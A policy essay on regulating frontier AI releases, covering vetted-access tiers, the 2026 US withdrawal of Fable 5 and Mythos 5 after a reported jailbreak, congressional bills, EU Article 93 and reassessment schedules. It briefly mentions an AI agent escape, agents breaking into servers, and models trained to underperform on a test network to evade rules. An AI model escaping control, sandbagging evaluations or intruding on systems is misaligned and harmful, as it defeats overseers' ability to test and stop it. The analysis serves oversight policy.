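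On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

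The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted users. This tier should work that way, because defenders can then start using the model while the developer improves filters that aren't ready for public release.

The weakness is that Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and Amodei's statement refers only to "the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company could lower that standard if a competitor released a better model. A regulator should set the standard in advance.

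### Comparison with laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before it can hold any of several dozen pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, which must keep records and report any theft, loss or release. Approvals last at most three years, and a person who is refused access has 180 days to appeal in writing.

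Most of this would improve AI programmes. Inspections are better evidence than attestations, and an expiry date forces someone to review old approvals. Regular review matters more for AI because models change faster than pathogens. Anthropic's tiers include new models as it releases them, so an organisation that passed the checks for one model may later get a much more dangerous one without further scrutiny. The developer should repeat the checks whenever a new model crosses a capability threshold.

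The comparison with pathogens fails in several ways. Someone who steals a vial can keep it and grow more, whereas a vetted user of a hosted model never has the weights. The developer can also record every request and cut off access in seconds, while an inspector has no such control over samples in a lab freezer. However, a user who has a finished exploit can send the file anywhere before the developer notices.

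The pathogen programme is also much smaller, covering a few hundred laboratories, while millions of people work in cybersecurity. Governments could not give all of them an FBI check and an inspector's visit, so they would have to reserve such thorough vetting for the higher tiers.

The comparison works much better for biology. A regulator could accept registration with the pathogen programme as partial evidence for access to a biology model. Registered scientists can already handle dangerous organisms, so giving them a model that explains how to grow one adds less danger than giving it to a stranger. The regulator would need another route for scientists who work only on computers and have no pathogens to register.

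### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Vetting only checks the person who applied. An attacker can still steal that person's login, and an approved employee can later become dishonest.

Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved users, and each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. Attackers would steal an average of 15 accounts a year. With 25 users per organisation, they would steal five. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic's limits on users and its rule that Defense Access users must adopt stronger logins by December 15 and stop using API keys, the long passwords that let software reach the model.

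Insiders are harder to stop. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, posted the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The pathogen programme later added ongoing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents. An AI developer can do something similar by monitoring approved accounts and requiring a second person at the user's organisation to approve the riskiest work. It could also require the organisation to prove that it controls a network before the model attacks that network. This would stop an employee or an account thief from using an honest company's account to attack someone else's network.

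### Small and foreign defenders

Large organisations find vetting easier because they already have security certificates, lawyers and managed devices. Meeting the same requirements can take up much of a five-person firm's annual budget. Former Glasswing members, many of them very large, also move into the top tier without a new review for the current models. Independent researchers can't get beyond Defense Access.

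Small organisations without access to the model can still get some of the benefit. A small hospital can hire an approved security firm, whose staff use the model and send the hospital the finished report. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects. If a large company finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, its smaller rivals benefit too. But none of this protects custom software that only a small organisation uses, and a firm that sells security tests will lose customers if its competitors have a much better model. A regulator could pay for shared test centres where small firms use secure computers instead of buying their own.

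Developers can also benefit from the restrictions they impose. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* interprets the heavier safeguards on Fable 5 as a sign that Anthropic intended to protect or entrench its lead. Motives are hard to prove either way, but a regulator can more easily check whether a developer applies the same criteria to competitors as to other applicants, and should require the developer to show it the applications the developer rejected.

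Foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. Until October, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 only to some vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received the earlier Mythos Preview, however. After the American order that removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a commenter on *American government takes down Claude Fable* argued that limiting frontier models to Americans would help safety very little and hurt people like the commenter a lot.

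This is mostly right. Criminals can steal an American's account, and attackers who break into a foreign supplier can use it to reach American companies. The case is stronger for excluding organisations whose government could force them to hand over their access. That exclusion would depend on a country's laws, so it should also apply to American-owned offices there.

### Privacy

Approved users get weaker filters but give up privacy, a trade that LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes as closer surveillance in exchange for access. Logs of their queries can be extremely sensitive, because a defender may ask the model about an unfixed security flaw in a bank's network. Anyone who stole the logs could use that information to break in.

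The developer could delete most logs after a fixed period and let reviewers open only the conversations that triggered a warning. It shouldn't stop logging altogether, because the filters in the Red Team tier block very little, and without logs the developer would have almost no way to discover that it had approved the wrong person. Organisations that can't accept logging can still use the public version.

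### Who decides whom to trust

Anthropic and the American government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access. The government probably knows things that a company does not, such as which security firms are fronts for foreign spies. But it may also want to reward its allies and punish its critics, and an applicant refused on security grounds will find it hard to tell whether security was the real reason.

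This danger is greater with any White House list of trusted partners. A firm can apply to another developer if one rejects it, but it may have no alternative if the government leaves it off the list. A company that fears losing its place may also stop criticising the government, even if nobody has threatened it.

Leaving the choice entirely to developers would not make it neutral. Anthropic's caution about military, intelligence and police customers is a political judgement, though a defensible one. It would be better for lawmakers to set the criteria in public and for an independent agency to apply them. The White House and the intelligence services could submit evidence about an applicant but should not make the decision. A court should be able to see that evidence in private if the applicant appeals. The agency should also publish approval rates by country and size of organisation to make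 favouritism easier to notice.

### When vetting is better than a stronger filter

Vetting users works better than filtering requests when honest and malicious users need the same thing and the honest ones can prove who they are. Writing exploits is the clearest case. A filter is the better choice if dangerous requests are distinctive and honest users are too numerous or too anonymous to check, as with questions about blood tests, which people should be able to ask without identifying themselves.

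Many models need both a filtered version for the public and a version for vetted users that includes the abilities the filter blocks. The regulator should still ask what share of legitimate work needs vetted access. If the filter blocks a third of ordinary programming, the developer should improve the filter before asking millions of programmers for identity documents.

Vetting also has to keep the risk below the limit. If one approved user in 10,000 is malicious, a programme with 15,000 users will contain one or two of them. This may be acceptable for a model that helps with ransomware, because monitoring can catch malicious users and the damage is usually limited. If the model could guide one of them through making a pandemic pathogen, the programme would need far fewer users and much closer supervision, and even then the remaining risk could be too high for any release.

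## Refusing or withdrawing a release

A regulator should refuse a release if limiting access to even a small group of vetted users would leave the risk above the limit. Refusals should be rare, since every earlier step gives the developer another way to reduce the risk. The clearest case is a model that could guide one dishonest scientist through making a pandemic pathogen. If a developer won't supply the evidence for a lighter tier, the regulator should also refuse the release until the developer supplies it.

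When a regulator refuses a release, the developer still has the model's weights, which someone may steal, and its staff can use the model to write software or train a successor. The regulator should therefore attach conditions to a refusal, covering how the developer must protect the model and how it may use the model internally. Without these conditions, the public would lose all of the benefits of a release and still bear part of the risk, while the developer would have a powerful tool that its competitors lack.

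Withdrawing a released model is usually more disruptive than refusing to release it, because companies have built products on it and a hospital may be using it to fight off an intruder on its network. Whether the disruption is justified depends on the harm that withdrawal would prevent. In the invented pathogen example, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year without working safeguards, or about 5.5 a day. If a published jailbreak defeated every safeguard and attackers used it at once, withdrawing the model for 18 days would prevent about 99 expected deaths. Now suppose a different jailbreak lets hackers do an extra $2 million of damage a day with a model worth $50 million a day to honest users. Withdrawing that model would cost 25 times what it saved. It would be sensible to switch off only the affected ability, which might be worth $1 million a day.

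For most dangers, the developer should first try to block the technique, switch off the ability or restrict it to vetted users. The regulator should withdraw the model only if these measures fail or take too long. But if the harm would be irreversible, the regulator should withdraw the model first and investigate while it is offline. An order to withdraw open weights can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it can't recall the ones people already have.

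The law has to let the regulator obtain the model and its test results, order the developer to hold or withdraw a release, and impose a penalty larger than the profit from disobeying. The developer needs to know the grounds for a refusal, how long it can last and where to appeal. The United States had no such law for AI in June 2026, when its government forced a company to take two of the world's leading models offline.

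### The American restrictions of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The order directed officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*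 quotes a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. The critic saw the order as a step toward licensing and objected that classification would hide the rules from AI companies' staff, most of whom have no security clearance.

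Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). It did this to ensure compliance, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

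The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The order could therefore apply to a French engineer in California as well as to a company in Paris.

The government's reason was a jailbreak that Amazon and five other companies found while testing Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The jailbreak reportedly gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is correct, the safeguards that justified a public release had failed, and anyone who learned the technique could use abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep for vetted users.

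On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 returned the same day, also in a limited release.

On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that exporting the two models no longer required a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the letter 18 days after the first order. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 gradually and that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

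The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) describes the NSA as leading the group that the president told to write the framework.

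Trump's AI framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it relies on developers' cooperation. This gap is serious because no later order can undo the release of an open model.

### Whether the June 12 order was justified

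The order looks poor beside the steps that a tiered rule would require:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Measure the added danger | Six companies reported a jailbreak; the government published no comparison with what other models could do |
| Set an acceptable level of risk | Officials were still working on the threshold |
| Judge law enforcement | The president had made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors only ten days earlier |
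| Choose and test safeguards | The jailbreak exposed a serious gap; Anthropic then added a classifier against the technique |
| Limit the model to vetted users | The order sorted users by nationality |
| Withdraw the release | Anthropic shut down both models for everyone |

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and others objected that Fable 5 added no new risk. If they were right, the shutdown prevented no attacks and took a useful tool away from defenders. If older public models or open-weight ones could already do what the jailbreak unlocked, Fable 5 added little risk. But if the jailbreak unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, criminals gained capabilities they could not get elsewhere, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted users. A tester could have settled much of this in a few days by giving the same hacking tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5, the best earlier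 public model and the best open-weight model. The government may have done this in secret, but it has given outsiders no way to check.

Nationality was as poor a test here as it is for vetted access, because the order treated a NATO ally's cyber agency the same as a ransomware group.

Still, officials had good reason to act quickly. Six companies had found a way around the main protection on a very capable model, and nobody could know how soon others would find it. A suspension of a few days while experts tested the model would have been defensible. The order may also have led Anthropic to build the new classifier sooner. But the government should have limited the suspension to the exposed cyber abilities, told Anthropic what to fix, and set a date to review the order.

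Critics also attacked the legal basis. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary, because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold and used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. It also argued that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic".

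The choice of law reduced Anthropic's chances on appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it has little chance of persuading a judge that the evidence was too weak.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 caused less disruption because no customers depended on the model yet. But it was worse legally, because OpenAI acted under pressure and so had no formal order to challenge, and the government never had to state its grounds. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory approval process without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The administration got a similar result by asking. After June 12, every developer knew what might follow a refusal, so developers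 are probably less free to refuse than the name "voluntary" framework suggests.

In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order was not transparent, fair or clear, and its grounding in technical facts was questionable.

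### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would provide such a process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
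|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who assesses the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can stop a release | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government, if the model is dangerous |
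| Standard | Federal approval of each advanced model | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Speed | The developer waits for approval | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger, under the July version |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a full licensing system, on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues see it as making the administration's current approach official. The default favours caution, because a model stays unreleased until somebody approves it. But how useful that approval is depends on its conditions. A regulator that had to approve any model with a completed safety assessment would only be checking that the assessment was done, while one that could demand proof of any level of safety could block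 any release.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the last step of a tiered rule. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before they sold them, so the law would cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would also be liable if a model harmed outsiders by doing something nobody intended it to do. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, adds civil penalties and a targeted emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

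The draft would cover development as well as deployment, so a regulator could act before a model was finished. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

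The draft's biggest weakness is the 18-month wait before most of the law applies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate the company alone could release seven more models during the wait. Meanwhile, the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers without the standards meant to guide them, which is worryingly similar to June, when the department acted without agreed thresholds.

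Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on private checking. She and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the first version on July 23, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Under that version, described in her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a very large developer must hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order that can also restrict the company's internal use of the model.

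Requiring "imminent" danger leaves a wide gap. A model that adds 50 expected deaths a year when the limit is 10 is far too dangerous for general release, but an attack on any given day is very unlikely. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July bill let developers decide whether to release even seriously threatening models. It also expected the market for verifiers to take years to develop. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the July version a "visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement power. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still has no binding federal standards, so the government would have less to cite when it wanted to use that power.

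The appeal process matters as much as who decides. The SAFE AI sponsors promise due process. American companies can challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress excludes such challenges, as it did for export controls. The court reviews whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds. This takes months, which is too slow for a developer whose model will be out of date by then. Any of the three bills would be better if it gave developers a right to a hearing within days of an emergency order, before a judge who can see classified evidence. The order should also lapse after perhaps 30 days unless the government shows why it should continue.

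None of these powers works if the developer can't switch the model off. After an escape like the one in July, a company might not know about every running copy of an agent. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a separate bill that would require a guaranteed way to shut down an AI system. This would be most useful for agents that run for days on customers' computers, where closing an account may not stop them.

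### Powers under state and European law

American states can punish developers mostly for failing to publish, report or keep their promises. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois that are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published safety framework, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident. The law does not let the state order a model off the market. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it also has no procedure for recalling a model. If a developer honestly reported that its model was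 extremely dangerous, followed a weak framework to the letter and released the model anyway, the state would have little basis to act under either law.

State officials would then have to use older laws, as California did in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in. A judge can order almost any remedy under such laws, including withdrawal of the model, but the state must first prove its case, and the judge may have no technical staff.

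The European Union has a much more direct power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern that the model endangers the EU as a whole. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can legally bind the provider to any commitments the provider offers.

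The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission's power under Article 93 has two drawbacks. It applies only to models already on the market, so the Commission can't use it to make a developer wait for approval. The Commission also has to show that a measure is "necessary and appropriate", and a dangerous jailbreak could easily spread before it completes a dialogue and then an evaluation. An American regulator could copy the range of measures in Article 93 and add a short emergency suspension.

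### The case for licensing and the case against it

Supporters of licensing point out that companies profit from releasing models while other people bear much of the risk. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent evaluations. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Governments already approve new medicines and aircraft designs before companies can sell them, and a frontier model could in principle do more damage than either.

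Others would rely mainly on publication and liability. Developers would disclose their tests, outside experts would criticise them, and a company that caused harm would pay for it. The government would not need to know in advance which models are dangerous. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. It argues that private verifiers have more expertise than a government office and would compete with one another, so the Commerce Department would need to intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent.

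The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government models to test before release since 2024. The institute relays a proposal that developers share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would be cheap and quick and need no new law, and the companies' record of cooperation supports it. But in June the government decided that cooperation was not enough, and it used an unsuitable law for lack of a better one.

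The institute's main warning is that any government power to block AI models will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The June order makes this worry hard to dismiss, since even observers who favour strong regulation couldn't tell whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked. But refusing to pass a licensing law doesn't remove the danger, because the administration found a way to block models without one, with secret thresholds and almost no right of appeal.

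Licensing can also protect big companies from small ones. A developer with thousands of staff can afford a year of tests and a team of lawyers, while a company with 30 people may give up. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier federal draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. Such exemptions help competition, but a firm with little revenue could still publish the weights of a dangerous model. A threshold based on the model's abilities would be safer, and public money could pay for small firms' tests.

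Stratfor raises the concern that limits on releases and exports could hurt American innovation, and expects them to help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The size of this effect is uncertain. An 18-day interruption does little to slow research, but a foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off. Many of the alternatives are open-weight models with no enforceable safeguards. A predictable review before release would damage foreign customers' trust less than a sudden withdrawal.

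Licensing seems justified for the few models that cross a threshold for severe capability, but excessive for the rest, for which publication and liability are cheaper and leave less room for abuse. The politics may be moving in this direction. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should reject an earlier federal bill, but said a similar one with stronger federal powers and more respect for state laws would be an excellent first step. All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place.

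### The problem of prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it occurs. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires permission before release will face the same suspicion.

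In a close precedent from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could reach a final decision.

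Courts haven't settled whether the same reasoning covers AI models. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. A hosted model is even further from a publication, because the company is selling a service that performs tasks. A law that stops the service from breaking into power grids restricts conduct more than expression. But the model's answers are mostly words, and users have a right to receive information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

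Under a tiered rule, refusal is most useful for open weights, but publishing a file for anyone to study is also the kind of release that looks most like speech. Courts would probably be more willing to accept a ban based on help with nerve agents than one based on persuasive disinformation, which the 2023 proposal also listed as a dangerous capability, because the second ban would restrict a model for the opinions it might spread.

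Lawmakers can reduce the risk by borrowing from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Supreme Court required a censor to act quickly, go to court to block a film and bear the burden of proof there. The last condition conflicts with making developers prove that their safeguards work. A law could instead require the developer to pay for testing and supply all the evidence, and let the regulator hold the release for a short fixed period. To extend the hold, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that the evidence shows too much risk.

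Even a lawful refusal can fail in practice. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped its case after a newspaper published similar information. Refusing to let a developer release a model's weights would become just as pointless once someone else released the weights of an equivalent model.

### Precise rules and broad principles

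A law could state exactly which models the regulator must refuse. For example, it could forbid general release of any model that takes control of a specified hardened network in more than half its attempts without human help. The developer could run the test itself and know the result before spending money on a launch, and officials would find it hard to favour one company over another. A judge could also check the result easily.

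Precise rules go out of date, and developers could evade them by training a model to do badly on one test network while it remained dangerous on others. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the British institute's hardest network, but within months GPT-6.2 Astra did so routinely. A rule based on an easier network would therefore soon have covered almost every frontier model, including ones whose safeguards worked well.

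A principle such as "release no model that poses an unreasonable risk" covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but a developer can't know what it means until the regulator has decided several cases, and a hostile official could apply it to almost anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a cautionary example from cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

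It is probably best for the statute to set the principle and the acceptable level of risk, and for the regulator to publish specific tests and update them every few months. A developer could release a model that passed all of them unless the regulator explained in writing what danger the tests had missed. A model that failed any of them would move to a stricter tier unless the developer could show that its safeguards made the result irrelevant.

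The administration's secret framework has the disadvantages of both approaches. Its tests may be precise, but outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them consistently. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't justify hiding the threshold, the deadline or the procedure for disputing a result, which officials can publish without revealing the questions.

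### When the regulator misses its deadline

A deadline protects developers from indefinite review, but the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement's strength would then depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

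Suppose a regulator can complete 20 full reviews a year and developers submit 30 models a year. If a model is approved when the regulator doesn't respond, ten models a year are released without a full review, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to submit its model when the office is busiest. If it is refused instead, ten models are waiting after the first year and 20 after the second, so a new applicant would wait about a year. By then most of the waiting models would be obsolete, and officials would face great pressure to let favoured companies jump the queue.

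What happens when a review misses its deadline should depend on the model. A quick screening test in the first few days could identify models with no sign of a severe capability, which the developer could release on schedule. If a hosted model showed signs of one, a missed deadline could automatically give vetted users access, so that defenders would get some benefit while the review continued. Open weights with a suspected severe capability should wait for a decision, but the developer should be able to ask a court to set a final date so that inaction doesn't become a ban.

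More staff would mean fewer missed deadlines. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the officials who review their products, and a fee for each frontier model would let an AI regulator grow with its workload. The law should fix the amounts so that a developer can't buy a faster or friendlier review. The regulator will also need salaries high enough to hire people whom the AI companies want, and enough computing power to run its own tests. It will probably have neither in the first year or two, so Congress should start by requiring full reviews only for models with the most dangerous capabilities.

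## Changing a model's tier after release

A tier reflects what testers knew about a model on a certain date. Later, users connect the model to new tools, attackers find jailbreaks, and the systems that criminals might target become harder or easier to attack. The regulator therefore has to keep revising tiers, including those of models that hospitals and companies already depend on.

Under the 2023 proposal for four tiers, developers would repeat a lightweight risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. A model with uncertain risks could move to the lightest tier after perhaps 12 months of monitoring. Developers would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

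### How often to reassess

Developers now often release a model's successor before the model's first three-month check is due. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, according to data in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). A three-month check of GPT-5.2 would have come six days after GPT-5.4's release. For GPT-6 Astra, the check would have fallen on December 3, 16 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

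An older model still needs checks for as long as people can use it, and three months is a long time for a broken safeguard to go unnoticed. In the earlier pathogen example, the model without safeguards added 2,000 expected deaths a year. A jailbreak that defeated every safeguard the day after a check could add 500 expected deaths before the next check.

Automated tests are cheap enough to run every month. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against the British institute's hardest network would cost about $2,000. Trials with human participants take much longer, so METR's suggestion of one every six months is more realistic for them.

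The 12-month monitoring period is also flawed, because a year with no reported misuse may only mean that nobody detected it. A model with 100 users for a year has had much less scrutiny than one with 100 million users for a month. The regulator should end monitoring once testers have tried the important new tools and techniques on the model, however long that takes.

### Events that should change a tier

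Some events are too urgent to wait for the next scheduled check:

| Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | AI agents break into another company's servers | Restrict the model at once, then investigate |
| Broken safeguard | A jailbreak unlocks the model's hacking abilities | Switch off those abilities until the developer repairs and retests the safeguard |
| New tool or technique | New software lets the model finish attacks it used to abandon | Retest with the software and restrict the model if the risk is over the limit |
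| Better safeguard | A retrained filter blocks fewer honest biologists and no fewer attackers | Loosen the rules after an outside test |
| Better defences | DNA suppliers start to catch disguised orders | Loosen the rules after measuring how well the defence works |
| Equal abilities freely available | An open-weight model matches a restricted one | Loosen the rules only for the abilities that match |

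The regulator should restrict a hosted model on early evidence, since it can reverse a mistaken restriction within days, but should loosen the rules only after a test. It should not relax a model's biology safeguards just because an open-weight rival matches the model at hacking.

Developers shouldn't be the only ones who can start a review, since they lose money if it leads to stricter rules. Amazon and other outside companies found the Fable 5 jailbreak. A regulator should take reports from competitors, evaluators and customers, and decide within a few days whether each one justifies a retest.

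### Preparing to withdraw a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, but its customers may need weeks to adjust. The 2023 proposal recommended avoiding uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be too dangerous. An electricity company, for example, shouldn't let a model run part of the grid unless the company can run that part without it.

Before release, the developer should write a withdrawal plan that names an older model to take over, lists every cloud service that runs the new one, and explains how to switch off a single ability or cut off a single group of customers. If Anthropic had been able to separate customers by nationality in June, it might have kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 running for Americans.

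Developers should also practise withdrawing a model, for example by moving 1% of traffic to the older model for an hour and seeing which customers' products fail. They should test the older model too, because the jailbreak that forced the withdrawal may also work on it.

### Gains from outside the model

A model's weights can stay the same while people learn to do much more with them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements "non-model gains". The main sources today are:

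- **Inference**, which means spending more computing on each task. With one such technique, a model of only 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems**, meaning the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
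- **Assets** that the original testers didn't have, such as secret data on software flaws or unpublished pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

The first of these is easy to underestimate because computing is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At that price, an attacker with $1,000 could make about 840 attempts. If each attempt had a one in 200 chance of success, a tester who made ten would see no success 95% of the time, but the attacker would have about a 98% chance of at least one. Real defenders might notice hundreds of attempts on one network, though an attacker could spread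 them over hundreds of networks.

Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. A regulator could specify the attacker in the tier's definition, for example a person with $10,000 and three months. If the price of computing halved, that attacker could buy twice as much of it, and the model would need a new test.

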